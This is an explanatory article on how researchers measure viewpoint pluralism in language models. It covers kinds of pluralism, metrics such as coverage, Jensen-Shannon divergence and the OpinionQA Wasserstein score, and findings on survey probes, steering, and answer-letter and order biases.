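# Measuring viewpoint pluralism in language models: survey questions and free-form opinionated text

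## What viewpoint pluralism is and what a measurement of it compares

In research on language models, viewpoint pluralism is the extent to which a model's answers to a contested question include the range of positions that people hold on it. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. People ask these models for opinions, reviews and advice on questions with no single correct answer, and researchers want to know how much of human disagreement appears in the replies. The basic unit is the viewpoint, which is a position on a question, with or without its reasons, that some people hold.

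Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. They consider three positions, which are to expand broadly, to expand with exemptions, and to keep current access. If a model were asked the question ten times, a narrow set of answers would recommend broad expansion every time, with different wording and perhaps a different benefit listed first. A pluralistic response could be ten answers that take different sides, or a single long answer that explains all three positions and the reasons for each.

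Real answers can be narrow in this way. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models and a sample of Americans about carbon emissions. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority view, which favored regulation, while the answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority view that weighed regulation against the economy. Someone who reads only one of these answers cannot tell from the text what is missing, so a measurement has to compare the answers with something outside the model.

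### Three kinds of pluralism

Most of the field uses the vocabulary of *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three things a pluralistic model might do.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable viewpoints on a question, whatever their popularity. The name comes from political science, where the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the general public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, and they allow designers to add restrictions, such as for safety. A response is Overton-pluralistic when it contains all the reasonable answers and no others. It is hard to decide which views to include, and a window that is too wide produces false balance by presenting a fringe position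 as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each position has would help, although the models of 2024 did this poorly.

Distributional pluralism means expressing viewpoints in the proportions in which a given population holds them. If half of a city's residents want broad expansion, about half of the model's answers should recommend it. A researcher who wants to pilot a survey on simulated respondents needs this kind of pluralism. One drawback, which Sorensen and colleagues point out, is that the model will often express a harmful opinion if many people hold it. Distributional pluralism also requires choosing a population, and it is unclear which one to choose for a general-purpose assistant. For many open-ended questions, nobody has counted how often people give each answer.

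Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully expresses a particular viewpoint, or the views of a particular group, when asked to. If a user tells the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, for example, its answer should follow that priority coherently. The danger is stereotyping, because a broad label such as a nationality or a religion covers people who disagree with one another.

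A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the format of the answer matters a good deal. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, re-examined earlier findings that alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, reduces the diversity of answers. They concluded that much of the apparent drop occurred because the tuned models left out irrelevant material and wrote longer answers, each covering what the untuned model had spread across several. A test that allows one position per answer would record this as a loss of diversity, while a test that scores the whole answer might not.

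Neutrality is also different from pluralism. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that a model can seem neutral by giving one centrist answer, which may leave out every minority view.

### Whose views form the human reference

Calling a model "pluralistic" is incomplete without specifying whose disagreement it should contain. The human reference is the group of people, and the answers or texts collected from them, with which researchers compare a model. Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of reference as independent of the kind of pluralism, and distinguish an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup whose members share social or demographic attributes.

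Whether a measurement pools the groups or compares answers within each one can reverse the result. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second say yes. A model that answers on behalf of each group swaps the two figures. When the groups are pooled, both the people and the model split evenly, so the match looks perfect. Within each group, however, 60 percent of the model's answers would have to change to match the people's.

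*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but less extreme pattern. It gathered 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulation from 2016 to 2026 and asked language models for feedback on proposed rules. Most models agreed most often with claims from government bodies (up to 68 percent of them) and least often with claims from labor unions (as few as 26 percent). How well such a model is judged to represent "the public" therefore depends heavily on which groups are counted as the public.

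Research has covered the combinations of pluralism and human reference unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a kind of pluralism and an empirical human reference. Some of the 29 fit more than one combination, so there are 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton entries use an aggregate population as the reference. By their criteria, none of the reviewed works tested whether a model covers the viewpoints that members of a particular country or subgroup regard as reasonable.

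Some studies compare language models with each other rather than with people. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compare assistants with their base models, which have learned from text but have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. Both get identical prompts, which helps isolate the effect of the later training. They argue that the result is conservative because a base model is already a compression of a filtered record of human knowledge. For the same reason, the method cannot detect a viewpoint that the base model never produced.

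A human reference also has errors. Survey percentages depend on the sample, the question wording, the order of the answer options and the survey date. In a small subgroup, the sampling noise can be larger than the difference between two models.

### Four steps, and two ways of taking them

Researchers who measure a model's pluralism against people always elicit answers from the model, turn them into countable units, collect a human reference in the same units, and compare the two. The two main methods are survey probes and free-text probes. In a survey probe, the model answers questions with fixed answer options, and researchers score its choices. The best-known example is OpinionQA, which is built from American opinion polls. In a free-text probe, the model writes an opinionated response, and researchers analyze the text's content.

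**Eliciting answers.** A survey probe gives the model the car-free question with options A, B and C. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. One way to get an opinion distribution, the share of answers that falls on each option, is to ask the question once and use the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C". The researcher can also ask many times and count the answers, or ask the model to estimate the percentages itself. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these three results as interchangeable.

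Many current models limit which method researchers can use. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report an error message that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some. The obvious substitute is repeated sampling, but its results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a low temperature a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and its answers vary more as the temperature rises. Some newer models no longer let developers change this setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature settings, and the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library for calling models, lists any non-default temperature as an error for Claude Fable 5.1. Researchers who test these models have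 to accept the variation that the default setting produces.

Another way to get varied answers is persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a described person. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tried both methods on 100 open-ended questions and seven chat models, including versions of Gemini and Kimi. Adding a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" made the opinions more varied in all seven models. It increased the spread 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple alternatives, while raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect. Yao measured only how far apart the opinions were, so the results don't show whether any actual schoolteacher holds them.

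Each option in a survey probe is a unit, but researchers must first divide free text into units. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada and colleagues, 2026) splits people's answers into single claims, while *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026), a study of book reviews, uses sentences. To decide which pieces make the same point, many researchers compute an embedding of each piece, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then cluster the pieces that lie near one another. Another option is a model judge, a language model that decides whether a text expresses a given viewpoint.

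Each of these tools makes mistakes, so the units need checking by hand. Peter and colleagues did this in a study of 92,800 short answers about climate solutions from 29 models. They used GPT-5-mini to extract keywords, grouped a sample of the keywords by embedding and clustering, corrected and labeled the groups themselves, and assigned the remaining keywords to the nearest group. On 195 hand-annotated answers, GPT-5-mini found 94 percent of the keywords. In a manual check, the final sorting into 48 topics was correct 89 percent of the time. Errors at that rate matter little for a common topic, but they could easily create or hide a rare one.

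**Collecting the human reference.** Survey probes can use existing polls, which come with a sampling plan and percentages. Free-text probes need texts that people wrote, such as reviews, forum threads or official submissions, and the writers are usually volunteers. Organized campaigns submit the same letter thousands of times, so in DOCKET, Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments and analyze one representative from each group. This keeps a campaign from dominating the reference, but the number of distinct comments no longer shows how many people hold a view. Such a reference is therefore better suited to judging the range of views than their proportions.

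### Comparing the two sides

In the car-free example, residents split 50/30/20 over broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A hypothetical model splits 70/30/0 over the same positions.

Coverage is the share of viewpoints in the human reference that appear in the model's output. Here the output includes two of three, so coverage is 2/3. This counts each viewpoint equally, in keeping with Overton pluralism. Weighting viewpoints by the number of people who hold them raises the score to 0.80. The two scores can differ widely. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control among their American participants. An answer that reflected only the largest, held by 61 percent, and a mixed position held by 5 percent would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

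Coverage on its own rewards a model for listing everything it can. If a model named all three positions on car-free streets and added three that no resident holds, its coverage would be perfect. Validity guards against this. It is the share of a model's viewpoints that also occur in the human reference, and in this case it is 3/6. Writing H for the set of human viewpoints and M for the model's:

Coverage = |H ∩ M| / |H|  and  Validity = |H ∩ M| / |M|

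In DOCKET, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched anything in the human comments. Part of the shortfall may come from using those comments as the reference, since a sensible objection that no commenter raised counts as a miss. Paraphrases can also inflate the number of viewpoints, because one position in three wordings counts as three unless the researcher merges them.

Unlike those two measures, total variation distance accounts for proportions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For 50/30/20 and 70/30/0, it is (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to move to another position for the shares to match.

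Entropy measures how evenly the answers in a single distribution are spread across positions. It is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits, where p is each position's share of the answers. It is zero when every answer is the same and about 1.58 bits when three positions have equal shares. The residents' entropy is about 1.49 bits and the model's is about 0.88, so the model's answers are more concentrated.

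Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions by subtracting the mean of their entropies from the entropy of their average. Here the average is 60/30/10, which has an entropy of about 1.30 bits, and the mean of the two separate entropies is about 1.18 bits, giving a divergence of about 0.11 bits. The measure is zero when the distributions are identical and can never exceed one bit. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would be 0.33 here, and others use natural logarithms, which would give 0.08. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same version.

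Two more invented models show how the measures come apart.

| Shares for the three positions | Coverage | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents: 50/30/20 | – | – | – | 1.49 |
| Model: 70/30/0 | 2/3 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Model: 90/5/5 | 3/3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Model: 20/30/50 | 3/3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.49 |

The 90/5/5 model covers every position but is twice as far from the residents, by total variation, as the 70/30/0 model, which omits one. The 20/30/50 model has full coverage and exactly the residents' entropy, yet half of its answers take the residents' least popular position. High entropy is therefore no evidence of distributional pluralism. The 70/30/0 model is closer to the residents than the 20/30/50 model by total variation, but slightly farther by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which penalizes a missing position more heavily.

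The distance between a model's answers and a group's can be small even when the model omits an answer that some of the group would choose. For example, if a subgroup splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, the total variation distance is only 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. Wu and Bodhwani, who give this example, recommend reporting missing answers separately.

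Coverage also depends on how many answers the researcher collects. A position that a model expresses in 5 percent of its answers has about a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten answers, and about a 99 percent chance in a hundred. A fair comparison between models, or between a model and a fresh sample of people, therefore needs the same number of texts from each.

A comparison for steerable pluralism has to include the model's behavior before steering. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the target group's before and after steering, and subtracting the second distance from the first. Suppose residents with limited mobility split 20/50/30 on the car-free question. The unsteered model, which splits 70/30/0, is at a total variation distance of 0.50 from them. If a prompt to answer as such a resident changes the split to 10/60/30, the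 distance falls to 0.10 and the gain is 0.40. If the prompt instead makes the model oppose any change in every answer, as a stereotype of the group might suggest, the distance grows to 0.70 and the gain is −0.20, even though the answers have changed a great deal.

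## How a multiple-choice survey probe scores a model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects such as guns, privacy, family life and trust in science. The dataset also includes the answers of the people Pew polled, with which a model's answers are compared. Later survey probes have changed the questions, the countries and the way of getting answers from a model, but many still use OpinionQA's score.

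### What polls offer

Like anyone who questions a model, pollsters must choose topics that matter, word questions so that they don't push people toward an answer, and find a sample that resembles the public. Pew picks households at random from the US Postal Service's address list, invites them to join a panel of about 10,000 people, and pays those who take part. Some households without internet access get a tablet. Pew tests draft questions in focus groups and interviews. It often asks a question without options first, then builds the options from people's answers, so the viewpoints listed don't come only from the survey writer.

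Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each of the 15 polls. Pew recorded their age, income, religion, party and other traits, and publishes a weight for each respondent to correct for people who are less likely to join or reply. Researchers can therefore use the same data to compare a model with the whole country or with any sizable group in it.

Fixed options also make answers simple to compare, without needing a clustering program or model judge to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. Anyone can ask a later model the same questions and compare the scores. The main drawback is that the results cannot include a position missing from the list. Polls also have weaknesses, since some people give the answer they think sounds respectable.

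### From answer letters to an opinion distribution

One OpinionQA question asks how much insufficient regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality. The options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much", "not at all" and "refused". The prompt gives the question, lists the options in Pew's order, labeled A to E, and ends where the answer should begin. The researchers then read off the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token.

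The answer letters rarely receive all of the probability. Suppose that A, B, C and D get 0.12, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, that E, the refusal option, gets 0.02, and that the remaining 0.68 goes to tokens that are not answers. Santurkar and colleagues ignore the 0.68, set the refusal aside, and divide each of the other four figures by their sum, 0.30. This gives an opinion distribution of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. These figures are invented, but a total this low is possible, since the only minimum the researchers report is that the letters received at least 30 percent of the probability on average. The final distribution does not show whether the letters received 30 percent of the probability or 99 percent.

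Refusals are measured separately because "refused" does not fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". In this example, the refusal figure would be 0.02 out of 0.32, or about 6 percent.

For each option, the researchers add up the weights of the human respondents who chose it, so a respondent with twice the average weight counts as two people. They do this once for the whole US sample and once for each of 60 demographic groups, such as people over 65, Republicans or Catholics. A later section discusses what these group results leave out about individuals.

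### The alignment score

The total variation distance ignores the order of the answer options. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as possible, but both are at a total variation distance of 1 from the public.

OpinionQA uses the 1-Wasserstein distance instead. It is the smallest amount of movement, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. Moving every answer from A to B costs 1, and moving every answer from A to D costs 3. With N options, not counting refusal, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a set of questions is

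Alignment = average over the questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

where W is the Wasserstein distance on one question. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. The formula treats all neighboring options as equally far apart, so the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as the step from "not too much" to "not at all". If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", the researchers place it at the average position of the others.

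For ordered options, W is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, counted from the first option onward. Suppose people answer A to D in shares of 40/30/20/10 percent and a model answers 10/20/30/40. The running totals after A, B and C are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the people and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the model. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so W is 1.0 and the score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. For a model that spreads its answers evenly across the four options, the gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, so W is 0.5 and the score is 0.83.

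| Model's answers to A/B/C/D (percent) | Distance W from people at 40/30/20/10 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0/0/0/100 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

On this question, a model that reverses public opinion gets a seemingly good score of 0.67, the same as a model that always gives the public's most common answer. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options scores higher than both, even though this requires no knowledge of the public. No model can score below 0.33 on this question because the public's answers are spread along the scale.

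An even spread also scores high on real surveys. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses 59 four-option questions from one of the Pew polls in OpinionQA, on which an even spread is at an average distance of 0.547 from the US sample, for a score of 0.82. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports even-spread scores on the World Values Survey, an international poll, of 0.80 for the United States, 0.75 for Myanmar and 0.86 for Mongolia, where opinion is close to evenly divided. The figure for the whole of OpinionQA may be somewhat different, but a score near 0.8 is clearly unimpressive, since most of the useful range lies above it.

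### What the first nine models scored

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. Four were base models, and the other five were trained further, in most cases with human feedback, meaning that people wrote or rated sample answers. The table gives scores with five ideological groups for two of OpenAI's base models, ada and davinci, and for text-davinci-003, the company's most recent tuned model in the study.

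| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base models were closest to moderates, and text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. But the scores differed more between models than between political groups. Text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than either base model did, and its distance from every group had grown, most of all from conservatives. Press accounts of such results tend to report only that the model is liberal.

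Ada scored highest of the nine models with every one of these groups, although it had only 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and davinci had 175 billion. This is probably because ada spread its answers more evenly across the choices, not because it had learned more about American opinion, since its scores are about what an even spread would get.

For a human comparison, the researchers applied the same formula to pairs of groups of people. Across all topics, most of the models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups, even the least typical, was closer to the public than any model was. This result slightly favors the groups, because their members are part of the public they are measured against.

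Training with human feedback changed which groups OpenAI's models resembled. Base models from both companies were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. OpenAI had reported that the workers who supplied its feedback were mostly young and college-educated, which partly matches these traits. Santurkar and colleagues don't treat the match as proof that the workers caused the shift, since OpenAI had not disclosed who worked on the models it sold. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning doesn't always cause this shift. All nine models scored low on similarity to people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

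Text-davinci-003 also gave nearly all of its probability, typically more than 99 percent, to a single option on most questions. Its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent, which is more unanimous than any real group of Democrats. The researchers sharpened each group's distribution until only its most popular answer remained. The model matched these sharpened versions of liberal and moderate opinion much better than the real ones, so it reproduced the typical liberal's answers but not the disagreement among liberals. It corresponds to the model in the worked example that answers 100/0/0/0 and scores 0.67. Comparing only the most popular answers would have made text-davinci-003 look highly representative of Democrats.

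On religion, both text-davinci-003 and its predecessor were closest to conservatives, so text-davinci-003 was not liberal on every topic. For each of the nine models, the group that matched it best overall was also its best match on only 39 to 62 percent of topics.

#### Steering

These results describe the models' default answers, so they concern distributional pluralism. To test steerable pluralism, Santurkar and colleagues chose 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. They separately tried three prompts that identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a line of biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept the result from whichever prompt came closest to the group's real answers. This favors the models, because a user who doesn't already know those answers couldn't choose the prompt this way.

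Steering moved every model except ada modestly closer to the groups, but usually by a similar amount for each, so a group that had matched poorly before steering still matched poorly relative to the others. After steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans, both still below the score for an even spread of answers on the Pew questions about the economy.

#### A probe, not a target

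Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe, "not a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices. No model can match every group perfectly, because no single distribution can equal both Democratic and Republican opinion on abortion. A strongly steerable model could deepen polarization by telling each user what people like them already think. The score describes whose answers a model's choices resemble, but whether that resemblance is desirable depends on what the model is for.

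They also checked that their conclusions held when the prompt changed. Shuffling the options lowered the scores slightly but didn't change the overall pattern, though later work on option order and answer letters has been less reassuring.

### From American groups to countries

OpinionQA covers one country in one language. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to many countries with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Its 2,556 questions come from Pew's international surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). The human reference for each country is the share of its respondents who chose each option.

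The GlobalOpinionQA similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. Unlike the OpinionQA score, it ignores the order of the options, so an answer one option away lowers the score as much as an answer at the opposite end of the scale. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, even though both run from 0 to 1.

The study tested one Anthropic model in three ways. With the questions as written, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could also be far more one-sided than theirs. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

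In the second experiment, the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond. The model's answers moved toward those of people in that country, sometimes by relying on a stereotype. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42 percent said it is acceptable. When the model answered as a Russian, it assigned 74 percent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "acceptable". Its written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

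The third experiment translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Translation did not make the answers most similar to those of each language's speakers. For example, questions in Russian still produced answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

### Newer models

Many current models no longer provide answer-letter probabilities, so recent studies often ask the model to write a percentage for each answer. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) did this with 144 World Values Survey questions and the OpinionQA score. GPT-5 had the highest average score of the models they tested, 0.862 across 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt.

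Their results on language differ from those of Durmus and colleagues. Prompting in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82 percent of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. GPT-5's score with China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 with a Chinese prompt, but its score with Germany did not improve with a German one. The newer models may be better at languages, but the two studies also got their answers in different ways, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the models alone.

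Such scores should be reported beside the score an even spread would earn, which shows how well a model could do knowing nothing. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model trained on almost no Mongolian text, scored 0.888 with Mongolia, its second-highest score among 66 countries and regions. Its score with the United States was 0.892. An even spread would have earned 0.863 with Mongolia and only 0.800 with the United States, so the model improved on it by 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.092 for the United States.

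When a model writes "40 percent would choose A", the percentage reflects what it has learned about people, and the model may not choose A when asked for an answer. Liu and colleagues had three open models respond on behalf of a country. On 37 percent of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer whose letter had the highest probability. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how Americans had answered the 59 Pew questions, and its average distance of 0.245 corresponds to a score of 0.92. That is well above the even spread's 0.82, but it measures how well the model can predict a poll and is only weak evidence of the opinions a user would get from it.

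Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked models for answers instead of percentages. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and kept each model's most common answer to each question. They then measured the distance on the response scale between that answer and the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On the questions that all ten models answered, average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores aren't comparable with OpinionQA's, because a single answer can never match a population that disagrees. Part of Opus 4.7's lead may come from its tendency to choose the middle of the scale, which is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer.

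The differences between groups are easier to interpret and resemble what Santurkar and colleagues saw in OpenAI's tuned models. On average, the ten models were closer to people with more education, to people with higher incomes and to less religious people. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group, 0.035 below the average. The widest gap was between countries, with Sweden scoring 0.09 above Bulgaria. Conclusions about any one model need more care, because opposite tendencies can cancel out in an average over ten models, as they did for the youngest and oldest respondents.

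Refusals have become harder to ignore. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 refused about 2 percent of the time, close to the 1.5 percent refusal rate among Pew's human respondents. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1 percent for DeepSeek V4. To compare the models on equal terms, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. Leaving out questions that models decline to answer may miss some of the most important disagreements.

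The most recent models can usually predict the direction in which a group's opinions differ from its country's. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 such differences in new opinion surveys. The two models got the direction right for 79 to 83 percent of them, counting an answer that stayed at the national figure as half right.

Researchers can also have a model answer as the members of a group. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol answered Pew questions as many different Americans, each with a written description. On three of the five questions, 97 to 100 percent of these simulated people gave the same answer. The results differed from the real survey figures by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 28 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

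## What option order, answer letters and answer format do to survey scores

Survey scores depend on the assumption that a model gives "A" a high probability because of the answer printed beside it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this assumption on 43 models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters, as in OpinionQA, and found that the letters and their order often affected these probabilities more than the answers did.

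Their 25 questions came from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and their human reference was the answers of about 3.2 million people. The questions ask for facts, such as sex or whether someone has health insurance, rather than opinions. They are useful because the spread of people's answers varies so much between questions. Answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, while most people answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A model that responded to the content would show a similar contrast. Instead, each base model's answers were about equally spread out on every question, and larger models' answers were spread more evenly. The spread differed far more between models than it did between questions for any one model.

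### A preference for the letter A

To measure the pull of a letter, the researchers kept the letters in alphabetical order and shuffled the answers. Every answer then appears beside "A" equally often, so a model that responds only to content picks "A" in 1/k of cases, where k is the number of options. A-bias is the departure from that figure:

A-bias = P(the model picks "A" when the answers are shuffled) − 1/k

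If a model picks "A" 60 percent of the time on the three-option car-free question, its A-bias is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter repeatedly. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models. A bias this large can decide a survey's result. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which answer came first.

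The answer labeled "A" is normally also the first in the list. To separate the effect of the letter from that of position, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters as well as the answers in a further test on base models. Both affected the models' responses, but the letter had the larger effect. The effect of position faded as models grew, while the effect of the letter persisted at all sizes.

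The researchers suspected that small models favor "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. When they replaced "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models began to favor "I". Using letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias somewhat, but position then mattered more, so relabeling the options doesn't solve the problem.

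### What remains after averaging over orders

Survey researchers often deal with order effects by giving different respondents different orders. The equivalent for a model is to ask the question in every possible order and average the results for each answer. The number of orders grows quickly, from six for three options to 720 for six. For longer lists, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped at 5,000 orders, or at 50 for OpenAI's models, where each query costs money.

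After this adjustment, base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly on every question, as one would expect if the letters had been driving the answers. Suppose a model always picks "A" on the car-free question. Each of the three positions appears beside "A" in two of the six orders, so each averages exactly one third. Averaging removed this bias, and the base models showed very little preference beyond it.

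Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but in most cases this didn't bring them closer to the census. Tuning clearly reduced the distance only in the largest models, with more than about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

#### Why some groups look well represented

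A model that spreads its answers evenly can seem to represent one group much better than another, even if it has no information about either. Suppose one group splits 30/25/25/20 over four ordered options and another splits 70/20/5/5. The model gets an OpinionQA score of 0.95 with the first group and 0.65 with the second.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, in the census data and again in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, that models seemed to match a group better when the group's own answers were more evenly spread. This explains some of what Santurkar and colleagues had reported. Within the categories of income, ideology and religion, the groups that the base models they tested matched best were those whose answers were closest to uniform. The models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and those groups' answers were the furthest from uniform. Such a ranking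 mostly reflects how the groups themselves answer, and is weak evidence about the text a model learned from or the people who rated its answers.

The explanation is less complete for large tuned models. On the OpinionQA polls, Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned versions of Llama 3, which had used the most computing power in training, did not fit the pattern when the options stayed in their original order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal and educated groups in OpenAI's tuned models could also be an artifact of letter and order bias. That is harder to believe now that the European study of ten commercial models has found a similar tilt toward educated and less religious people. That study used one written answer per question, and a single answer can't be spread evenly across the options, although a tendency to choose the middle of the scale could still favor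 some groups.

### Order effects in newer models

Recent results suggest that answer letters now have much less influence on some commercial models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini on questions that ask for a verdict. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, and listing a verdict first made models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. In 83 percent of model-question pairs, the model gave the same verdict in all 33 runs, which covered both orders. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which leaned toward the last option by as much as 23 points on yes-or-no questions, but toward the first by 16 points when asked to restate its verdict in an open format. These results are indirect evidence about survey probes because the tests were not opinion polls.

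Small models remain sensitive to the direction of the response scale. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a model with under four billion parameters, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This sensitivity is a practical problem for survey probes because researchers often use small open models, which are cheap and give full access to token probabilities.

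### Whether models share people's response biases

People are sensitive to question format too. If models were sensitive in the same ways, the distortions would partly cancel when researchers compared models' answers with people's. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models share these biases. They used 2,578 pairs of questions, most of them based on Pew questions, with one change between the two versions. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation and collected 50 answers to each version.

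Five of the changes are known to affect people:

- People tend to agree with a statement when a question asks whether they agree.
- They answer differently when a question asks about "forbidding" something and when it asks about "not allowing" it.
- In written surveys, they favor options near the top of the list.
- If a scale has a middle option and the survey adds "don't know", people without an opinion divide themselves between the two.
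- If the survey removes the middle option, they move to the mildly positive and mildly negative ones.

The other three changes were typing errors and scrambled letters, which don't alter people's answers.

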